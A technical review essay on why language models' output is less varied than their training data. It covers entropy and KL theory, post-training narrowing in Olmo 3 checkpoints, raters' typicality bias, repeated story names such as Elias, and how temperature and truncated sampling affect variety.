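Suppose "slow" is a complaint in 97 percent of book reviews but praise in the 3 percent that discuss meditative fiction. A model could reach a fairly low loss by treating the word as a complaint everywhere. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why training tends to find that kind of solution first.

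They split the total loss L into the part from majority examples, L₁, and the part from minority examples, L₀:

L = L₁ + L₀

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers L fastest. If every example has about the same influence on that direction, a 3 percent minority has only 3 percent of the total influence, so the early steps mostly lower the majority loss, L₁. Once L₁ is near its minimum, the majority examples have less influence and the minority examples begin to matter, but their influence is small, so the minority loss falls slowly.

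Bachoc and colleagues call a solution that minimizes L₁ alone "stereotypical" and one that minimizes the whole loss "representative". They prove that, under certain conditions, each stereotypical solution has exactly one representative partner, and that the distance between their parameters is at most

4τ/δ

Here τ is an upper bound on the slope and curvature of the minority loss, and δ is a lower bound on the curvature of the majority loss near its solutions. A small minority makes τ small, so the two solutions are close together. The small difference between them still contains everything the model has learned specifically about the minority.

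In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on two classes, with a minority of about 3 percent. The parameters of the stereotypical and representative solutions differed by only 0.6 percent, but getting from the first to the second took 469 passes through the data.

All of the experiments use tables or images, so the theory is only a possible explanation of how language models behave. The proof also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around each solution, which may not be true of very large networks. The theory is mainly about the speed of learning. With enough training, gradient descent reaches a solution that gives minority examples their full weight, so the bias comes from stopping early and not from the loss itself.

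### Why next-token training does not lower average entropy

Rare patterns may lag behind during training, but the model's output does not necessarily end up narrower than the data. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that once training has settled, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is one kind of variety, is at least as high as in the data.

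For a given context, let dⱼ be the probability of token j in the data and mⱼ its probability in the model. The model computes a score zⱼ for each token and converts the scores to probabilities:

mⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(zₖ)

The cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimizes, and the model's entropy are then

loss = −Σ dⱼ ln mⱼ = −Σ dⱼ zⱼ + ln Z

entropy = −Σ mⱼ ln mⱼ = −Σ mⱼ zⱼ + ln Z

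The only difference is that the loss weights the scores by the data's probabilities and the entropy weights them by the model's.

Now multiply every score by a common factor s. A factor above 1 makes the model more confident in every context, and a factor below 1 makes it less confident. At s = 1, the loss changes at the rate

Σ mⱼ zⱼ − Σ dⱼ zⱼ

Training has reached a stationary point when no small change to the parameters affects the average loss to first order. One such change is rescaling the model's final layer, which multiplies all the scores by s. The rate above must therefore average zero over all contexts, so the average entropy equals the average loss.

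The loss is also the data's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, so

average model entropy = average data entropy + average KL(data ‖ model)

If the model were too confident overall, shrinking all its scores would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have settled. Once training has settled, the model's average entropy can't be lower than the data's, because KL divergence is never negative.

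Suppose 90 percent of the reviews of novel A call it gripping and 10 percent call it slow, while the reviews of novel B are split evenly between the two words. A model that can't tell the novels apart does best by giving "gripping" a probability of 70 percent for both.

| | Data entropy | Model entropy | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.441 |
| Novel B | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
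| Average | 0.509 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

The model's average entropy equals its average loss and is higher than the data's, but for novel B alone, the model is less varied than the data. The guarantee applies only to the average, so it allows narrowing in some contexts as long as greater variety in others offsets it.

Developers usually stop training before a model has fully converged, so Zucchet and Linderman checked the prediction on real models. It held closely for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and for the eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion. Larger models had lower entropy because their loss was lower, so by this measure their output is less varied than that of smaller models but closer to the training data.

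Zucchet and Linderman interpret the extra entropy as probability leaking to tokens that would not occur in the data, so some of it may produce mistakes rather than useful variety.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The proof depends on the direction of the divergence. Pretraining minimizes forward KL, which weights errors by the data's probabilities:

forward KL = Σ dⱼ ln(dⱼ/mⱼ)

Reverse KL weights them by the model's:

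reverse KL = Σ mⱼ ln(mⱼ/dⱼ)

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for leaving out something that occurs in the data. Reverse KL heavily penalizes it for producing something that is rare or absent in the data. The two can therefore rank the same models differently, as they do for two of the models of the novel from the first section:

| Compared with the corpus | Narrowed model | Flattened model |
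|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Infinite | 0.34 |
| Reverse KL | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The narrowed model never gives the satire reading, so its forward KL is infinite. It still scores better on reverse KL, because it gives only opinions that are common in the corpus.

Pretraining can't use reverse KL, because developers have samples of human text but not the probabilities behind them. Developers can use it in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 models of different sizes into a smaller student on mathematics problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Whether the student trained on the teacher's solutions or its own mattered much less.

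Reverse KL doesn't always reduce variety. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, it raised entropy when the student had more contexts than it could fit or when the teacher's probabilities were very spread out. The entropy identity has no equivalent for reverse KL, so its effect on entropy depends on the task.

### Comparing continuations with the training text

Wu and Farnia used a different measure, the conditional Vendi score, and found that models' output was less varied than their training data. They took paragraphs from the models' training corpora and used the first three tokens of each as a prompt and the next two as the reference. Each model then continued the same prompts. They computed the score, which discounts the variety already in the prompts, over 20,000 pairs of prompts and continuations.

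Plain sampling in this table means sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. GPT-Neo is an older open model trained, like Pythia, on a corpus called the Pile.

| Model | Training text | Plain sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 339 | 297 (−12%) | 219 (−35%) |
| Pythia 1B | 263 | 242 (−8%) | 176 (−33%) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 260 | 239 (−8%) | 179 (−31%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 339 | 298 (−12%) | 227 (−33%) |

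The figures for plain sampling are the best evidence about pretraining, because greedy decoding itself reduces variety. They suggest a modest loss of variety that persists in a larger, newer model.

The conditional Vendi score compares continuations across similar prompts, so an effective number of 297 does not mean that OLMo has 297 ways to continue a single prompt. OLMo's score is 219 even with greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation per prompt.

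The size of the gap also depends on the amount of text. For Olmo 3 7B, the shortfall under plain sampling was 6 percent with 2,500 pairs and 12 percent with 20,000, and the scores were still rising.

Wu and Farnia also counted words from fixed lists, which requires no embeddings. In OLMo's setting, the training continuations mentioned 95 countries, with an effective number of 54.4. Plain sampling produced 83 countries, with an effective number of 41.9, and greedy decoding produced 82, with an effective number of 26.9. "UK" made up 20.0 percent of country mentions under greedy decoding, compared with 8.4 percent in the training text. Sports and occupations followed the same pattern. The main result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the embedding model, although such small word counts are weak evidence about variety in longer text.

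The shortfall was smaller when the model had more context. For 16-token continuations by OLMo under plain sampling, it was 5 percent with eight-token prompts and 1.5 percent with 32-token prompts. Wu and Farnia found a shortfall at every length they tested.

### Two results in apparent conflict

Both studies tested Pythia models on the Pile, so different models or training data can't fully explain why one found at least as much variety as in the data and the other found less. But the two studies measured quite different things.

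| | Zucchet and Linderman | Wu and Farnia |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Entropy of the probabilities for the next token | Conditional Vendi score of complete continuations |
| Text before each token | Always real training text | A real prompt, then the model's own tokens |
| Part of the corpus | A broad sample of training text | The openings of selected paragraphs |
| Similar wordings | Count as different | Count as partly the same |

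Several of these differences could matter. The entropy identity allows narrowing in some contexts, possibly including very short prompts. Wu and Farnia's prompts also lack the text that originally came before them. Their paragraphs could come from anywhere in a document, but a model given only three tokens may continue as if a document were just beginning.

Another possibility is that the model spreads its probability over many wordings of a few ideas, which would raise token entropy without adding much variety in meaning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because lexical diversity was lower too, with a distinct-2 of 0.71 for OLMo's training text and 0.56 for plain sampling. Neither paper tests any of these explanations against the other paper's measure, so their evidence doesn't explain the conflict.

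An older experiment suggests how a model could lose rare material without becoming more confident overall. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) wanted to compare a model's probabilities with the true ones. No one knows the true probabilities for English, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

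The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability. Some underestimation is unavoidable because, for sentences drawn from the true distribution, the average of ln(model probability) − ln(true probability) is minus the forward KL divergence, so it is negative for any imperfect model. More informatively, the error was larger for rare sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but it leveled off above zero.

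The probability missing from rare but well-formed sentences had gone to malformed sentences, not to the most common ones. When LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in sentences, they found that the model gave many of the results too much probability.

This fits Zucchet and Linderman's account of probability leaking outside the data, and shows that high entropy and a poorly represented tail can occur together. It may not explain Wu and Farnia's result, because malformed text often scores as highly diverse and so could raise their measure instead of lowering it. LeBrun and colleagues also used small models and an artificial language that is probably less structured than English.

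### Reweighting continuations to recover variety

Wu and Farnia propose a remedy that requires no retraining. They generate ten continuations for each prompt and start each continuation with a weight of one tenth. An algorithm then shifts weight toward continuations that raise the conditional Vendi score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. The total weight for each prompt stays the same, so the method can't raise the score by favoring unusual prompts.

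With 20,000 samples, the method raised OLMo's score from 366 to 377, Pythia's from 372 to 383 and GPT-Neo's from 341 to 354, gains of about 3 to 4 percent. The earlier scores come from a different setup, so these gains don't show how much of the gap to the training text the method closed.

In a smaller test, Wu and Farnia had a model complete the sentence "A vibrant city in Northern America is" 1,000 times. Reweighting reduced Toronto's share from 20.6 to 17.7 percent and Vancouver's from 19.8 to 13.7 percent, while Miami's rose from 1.8 to 4.6 percent. The effective number of answers increased from 13.3 to 17.3. The answers became more varied, but Wu and Farnia did not compare these shares with the corpus, so it is unclear whether the answers also became more faithful to it.

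Wu and Farnia prove that their adjustment can't take the model further from the data, as measured by the distance it uses, if the target level of diversity matches the data's. The proof assumes that the adjustment can produce any distribution, including the true one. In practice it can only reweight continuations the model has already generated, so it can't restore an answer missing from them.

Wu and Farnia also compared reweighting with the simpler method of raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of about 1.9 matched the diversity score of OLMo's training text, but 7 percent of the output fell outside the estimated range of real continuations, compared with 2 percent after reweighting. They also used an independent language model to measure how surprising each set of continuations was, and the average was 4.68 for the training text, 4.94 at the high temperature and 3.71 after reweighting.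 They treat a lower figure as better, but if the goal is to resemble the training text, the high-temperature output did better on this measure.

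## How fine-tuning and preference data narrow a model

Post-training usually reduces variety more than pretraining does. Wu and Farnia found a shortfall in variety of at most 12 percent under plain sampling, while Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained versions of Olmo 3 kept little more than a third of their base model's semantic diversity.

### Three routes from one base model

The Allen Institute released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from the same base model. Apart from the base model itself, they belong to three lines:

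- The three Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning followed.
- The three Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, including several GPT models.
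- The six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The models responded 16 times to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from school mathematics to fiction. The researchers deleted the reasoning from the Think models' responses before measuring them. The table shows mean pairwise embedding distance, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
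|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity came in supervised fine-tuning, while a large part of the Instruct line's came in preference optimization. By the Vendi score, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively distinct answers in 16 attempts, and the finished models in both lines gave about 1.8.

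Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it can narrow a model simply by fitting its data well. If two teachers answer in similar ways, a model that fits their answers perfectly will have little variety. Its output will be much narrower than the base model's, even though it is as varied as the fine-tuning data.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning removed 45 percent of the base model's diversity on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 80 percent on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, preference optimization increased the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37 points.

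The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity, but they improved much less. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. A judging model picked their stories over the base model's only about half the time. They therefore probably kept some of their diversity because the training changed them so little.

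One RL-Zero model is an exception. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5 percent of HumanEval's programming problems in one attempt, up from 1.6 percent, and its overall diversity on that task stayed slightly above the base model's. Reinforcement learning can evidently help a model solve far more problems without a large loss of overall diversity.

### Broader data or a different starting point

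The Instruct line started its supervised fine-tuning from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. The gap between 62 and 38 percent therefore does not measure the effect of broader data alone.

On average, diversity fell to 38 percent of the base level during the Think training, then rose to 62 percent during the Instruct training, leaving a net loss of 38 percent. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery may partly reflect the effects of retraining a narrowed model. The base model might have lost much less diversity if it had been trained directly on the same broad data.

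The two datasets differ in more than their number of sources, since the Instruct data also leaves out the reasoning traces and adds examples of calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly advise developers who value variety to use several teachers, but a proper test of that advice would change only the number of teachers. Despite its broader data, the finished Instruct model was also no more varied than the finished Think model.

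To test whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing, they also gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which forced a direct answer. They concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for mathematics, code and questions about contested values, but not for summarization. The finished model's diversity roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35.

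Quality fell at the same time. On one set of news articles, the share of summaries that a judging model preferred to the reference summary dropped from 98 to 50 percent, so some of the regained diversity may come from bad summaries. Even so, the conclusion that the narrowing lies in the model's weights, not in the format of its answers, is less general than the paper suggests.

### More varied wording, less varied meaning

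On many tasks, the finished models expressed less varied content in more varied language. These are the scores for the base model and the finished Think model, with expectation-adjusted distinct as the lexical measure. PRISM contains questions about contested values.

| Task | Lexical diversity, base → Think | Semantic diversity, base → Think |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
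| PRISM | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 |
| XSum | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 |
| GSM8K | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 |

Measured by wording alone, the stories became far more varied after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues say that the models are expressing the same meaning in different words. That fits the semantic scores, but it may not fully explain the rise in lexical diversity. Base models often repeat themselves in long responses, which lowers their lexical scores, so some of the increase may come from post-training reducing this repetition.

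The increase also did not occur on every task. The Think model's wording and meaning both became less varied on GSM8K, on a set of algebra problems, and on two of the three programming tasks.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues scored correct responses separately to show how much of the loss of diversity came from removing errors. On GSM8K, the Instruct model's diversity was 0.094 lower than the base model's over all responses and 0.061 lower over correct responses, so about 65 percent of the loss remained among correct responses.

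The same calculation for four tasks gives very different results. MBPP is another set of programming problems.

| Task | All responses, base → Instruct | Correct responses, base → Instruct | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

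Karouzos and colleagues report shares of 83 percent for IFEval, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP and less than 10 percent for HumanEval. Most of these are reasonably close to the shares in the table. But for MBPP, 38 percent is the share of the loss that came from removed errors, so they may have swapped the two shares.

The HumanEval result should also be read with caution. The base model produced a correct program within 16 attempts for only 14 percent of the problems, so its diversity among correct answers was measured only on that small and probably easy group, while the Instruct model's was measured on nearly all of them.

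A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model for several answers and take the most frequent one, but this helps less when the model has lost correct alternatives. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4 percent. The Think model had less room to improve, but its attempts were also so similar that extra ones added little information.

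Stories and contested questions have no correct answers to separate from incorrect ones. The judging model preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time, even though the Think model's stories were more alike. On PRISM, the Think model lost 78 percent of the base model's semantic diversity, but the scores don't show which views disappeared.

### How a reward changes the output distribution

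Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model when the examples are narrow. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can also narrow it by raising the probability of outputs that earn a higher reward.

For a given prompt, let ref(y) be the probability of response y before this stage of training, π(y) its probability afterward, and r(y) its reward. The usual objective is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

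Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/ref(y))

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

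β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens when the model's output distribution equals π*. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum under its assumptions about how people choose between responses.

The formula multiplies each response's earlier probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose two opinions of the novel are equally likely before training and earn rewards of 1.0 and 1.1. If β is 0.1, the second becomes 2.7 times as likely as the first. If the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.01, the second becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so a slight difference in reward nearly eliminates the first opinion.

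A reward doesn't have to narrow the output, though. If rare opinions earned higher rewards, the optimum could be more varied than the original model. Skobelev and colleagues make the general point that whether the optimum is too concentrated depends on the reward, the earlier model and the human responses used for comparison.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. If the reward only checks the answer, every correct response gets the same maximum reward, so the reward does not favor any particular method or wording. This may help explain why the RL-Zero models stayed varied. It does not explain the Instruct model's 37-point loss on GSM8K, so we cannot reliably predict the effects of training from the optimum alone.

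### Raters' preference for typical text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tendency in ratings typicality bias. They treat the reward as the sum of a response's true usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for being typical, with the base model's probabilities as the measure of typicality:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln ref(y)

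A positive α means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp(α ln ref(y)/β)

The last factor equals ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful responses, the factor containing u is constant. What remains is the original distribution raised to the power γ, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. If a base model matched the corpus of book reviews and all five opinions were equally useful, the results would be:

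| Opinion | Before training | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Well written but slow | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| Overrated | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| Confused | 7% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| A missed satire | 3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

In this example, the satire reading disappears because raters slightly prefer what is already common and training magnifies that preference, even though no rater dislikes the satire reading. A perfectly accurate reward model would not help, because the bias is in the ratings.

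To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using the probabilities of one large base model and 0.65 using those of another. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

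They also found that, across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. The dataset in which GPT-4 made the choices showed the same tendency, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove it.

This is good evidence that raters tend to prefer more typical responses, but weaker evidence that they value typicality itself, because two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone. If clear writing is also more probable under a base model, some of the estimated bias is a preference for clarity.

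The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimates of α use the average log probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is 0.0057 on the whole-response scale. With β at 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 you get by putting 0.57 straight into the formula. Even 1.06 could matter, since whole responses often differ enormously in probability, but it is far milder than the sharpening in the table. *Verbalized Sampling* makes a plausible case that typicality bias contributes to narrowing. To measure how much it contributes, researchers would have to train the same model on preference data with and without the bias.

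### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Typicality bias amplifies what a model already favors, so it does not fully explain why a model favors things that are rare in its training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found such favorites in short stories written by models.

Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, each answered each of five simple prompts, such as "Write a story," 1,000 times, for a total of 20,000 stories. More than half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and 26.5 percent had a character named Elias. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (including keeper and clockmaker) and "lighthouse".

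Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words. They could examine only the Allen Institute's training data, because the other companies don't publish theirs. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
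| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The post-training data contains 78,958 stories, of which about 3,053, or 3.9 percent, include at least one of the 11 words. The number of lighthouse stories is lower still, because the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". If the model had reproduced the proportions in this data, about one in 26 of its stories would have included at least one of the words.

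The words became more common in the later stages of training. They appear in 3.0 percent of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 percent of those for preference optimization and 10.9 percent of those for reinforcement learning. The later stages can have a large effect with few examples, so a small set of stories could plausibly outweigh a much larger one.

Hamilton and Mimno found where the words are most concentrated, but they did not retrain the model without those stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing their work as tracing the pattern end to end, from output to source documents. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the words only in the chosen response of each preference pair. Preference optimization depends on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so it would be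 useful to know whether the words were less common in the rejected ones.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the other stories in the post-training data may explain why models write about lighthouse keepers. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, and some contains adult content. If alignment training teaches a model to avoid both, it might be left with inoffensive stories about lighthouse keepers. Hamilton and Mimno present this as speculation and leave testing it to future work.

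Overall frequency may also be the wrong comparison. Someone who asks for fan fiction usually names the characters, so those stories are a poor guide to answering a request with no details. The relevant comparison is with stories that answer similarly open requests, where the 11 words may be much more common. A name would not need a large share, either. If hundreds of names each have a small probability, sharpening could make one with a slight lead dominant.

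Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in four languages from a larger set of 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters from the same model shared a name 7.3 percent of the time on average, as often as if the model chose evenly among about 14 names. When they banned the names that a model was known to overuse, it began to repeat others. This suggests that the problem is not confined to particular names, so removing Elias from the training data might change the favorite name without making names more varied.

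### Fine-tuning toward human variety

Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. They study the collision gap, which is the model's collision probability minus that of the target distribution (the one the fine-tuning data comes from). The gap is positive when the model repeats itself too much and negative when it is too varied.

Suppose developers train the same model many times on different samples from the target. Let pᵢ be the target's probability for option i, qᵢ the probability that one trained model gives it, and bᵢ the average error over all the training runs, so that the average of qᵢ is pᵢ + bᵢ. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

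average of Σ qᵢ² = Σ (pᵢ + bᵢ)² + Σ variance(qᵢ)

Expanding the square and subtracting the target's collision probability, Σ pᵢ², gives

average collision gap = Σ variance(qᵢ) + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

The variance term is never negative, so differences between training runs add to repetition. In an extreme case, each run trains on a single book review, and the model learns to repeat that review's opinion. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities match the corpus exactly, but each model only ever gives one opinion.

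The squared error, Σ bᵢ², also pushes toward repetition. Only the last term, which Skobelev and colleagues call alignment, can be negative. It is positive if the model tends to overestimate common options and negative if it tends to underestimate them. Two of the models of the novel show the difference, with the variance set to zero:

| | Squared error | Alignment | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
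| Narrowed model | 0.117 | 0.207 | +0.323 |
| Flattened model | 0.141 | −0.282 | −0.141 |

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to its target can't have a large gap in either direction:

|collision gap| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so the gap has to shrink with enough data and a good fit. The bound also holds when a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matches. But the bound is of little use for long responses, because small errors at each token can add up to a large divergence.

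Researchers tested the theory by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the least data and too repetitive when trained on most of the larger datasets. Models that started with a preference for common tokens were too repetitive mainly because of variance and squared error. Alignment accounted for at most 31 percent of their gap.

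The next experiment used human answers from three large opinion surveys. Skobelev and colleagues took four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, described a demographic group to each, and asked for that group's answer to a multiple-choice question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers were too uniform. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1.

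A small amount of fine-tuning made that fourth model worse. Its ratio on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, rose as high as 2.22 before falling. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

The collision ratio can be 1 even if the answers have shifted, but the answers also became more accurate. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make two distributions match. Its median fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning to between 0.06 and 0.11 after fine-tuning on all the data. The collision ratios also stayed close to 1 in a comparison with respondents whose answers were not in the training data.

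Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of model-written programs with that of human solutions to the same problems. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than humans did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The median ratios of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four toward 1. The comparison excluded programs with invalid syntax, so syntax errors alone do not explain the Qwen models' extra variety.

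These findings are compatible with the losses in Olmo 3 because supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the variety of its examples. Answers from thousands of survey respondents contain disagreement that answers from two teacher models may lack. The survey and programming models had already been through post-training, so suitable human data can undo at least some narrowing. But the surveys offered a fixed list of answers and the programs solved defined problems, so neither experiment shows that a few thousand examples would restore variety in stories or advice.

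The result also does not extend to preference optimization. Skobelev and colleagues split the collision gap after preference training into two parts:

collision gap = (trained model − optimal model) + (optimal model − human target)

Each name stands for a collision probability, and the optimal model is the π* that maximizes the reward minus the penalty. More data can shrink the first part by bringing the trained model closer to the optimal one. The second part remains if the optimal model is less varied than people are. When raters favor typical text, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

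## How sampling settings and prompts change variety

Training fixes the probabilities a model computes for a given prompt. The software that runs the model usually alters these probabilities according to its sampling settings before it picks a token, and a different prompt produces different probabilities. Changing the settings or the prompt can therefore make output narrower or more varied without retraining.

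### Four rules for picking a token

The software divides each token's score, zᵢ, by the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which is the same sharpening that typicality bias produces when γ is 2. Three other common rules delete tokens and rescale the rest:

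- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus, sampling goes down the ranking until the tokens it has kept have a total probability of at least p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

Suppose a model matches the corpus of book reviews exactly, and each opinion of the novel begins with a different token, so the sampling rules apply directly to the opinions.

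| Opinion | Unaltered | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 (or top-k 3) | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 50% | 73% | 35% | 56% | 52% |
| Well written but slow | 25% | 18% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Overrated | 15% | 7% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Confused | 7% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| A missed satire | 3% | 0.3% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

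At a temperature of 0.5, all five opinions remain possible, but the satire reading would appear only about once in 380 responses. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the opinions up to and including "overrated", where the running total reaches 90 percent, and removes the two rarest. Min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 5 percent, a tenth of the most common opinion's 50 percent, and removes only the satire reading.

Developers often combine the rules. *Lost in Sampling* (Awad, Conde and colleagues, 2026) lists the released settings for several open models. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they are a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20. In the book example, top-p alone would keep three opinions at 0.8. But if the temperature is applied first, "gripping" and "slow" rise to a total of 84 percent, so top-p keeps only those two and the effective number drops to 1.8.

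### Small cuts over a whole passage

The software applies these rules at every token, so their effects compound. Suppose a passage has 20 points where the model has a real choice, and top-p removes 10 percent of the probability at each. The passages that can still appear had a combined probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, before truncation. The passages that made up the other 88 percent can no longer appear. Some of them would have been incoherent, which truncation is meant to prevent.

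Raising the temperature keeps every token available but makes mistakes more likely at every step. Suppose the two most probable tokens at each position in a ten-token answer are valid, and each token is ten times as probable as the one ranked below it. The two valid tokens then have 99 percent of the probability at each position, and there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, valid answers.

| Temperature | Share of answers that are valid | Effective number of valid answers |
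|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 248 |

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. The proof assumes, as in the example, that probabilities fall by a constant factor down the ranking and that valid tokens come first. If nearly all output must be valid, each position where the model has a choice then cuts the share of valid answers it effectively uses by about half or more.

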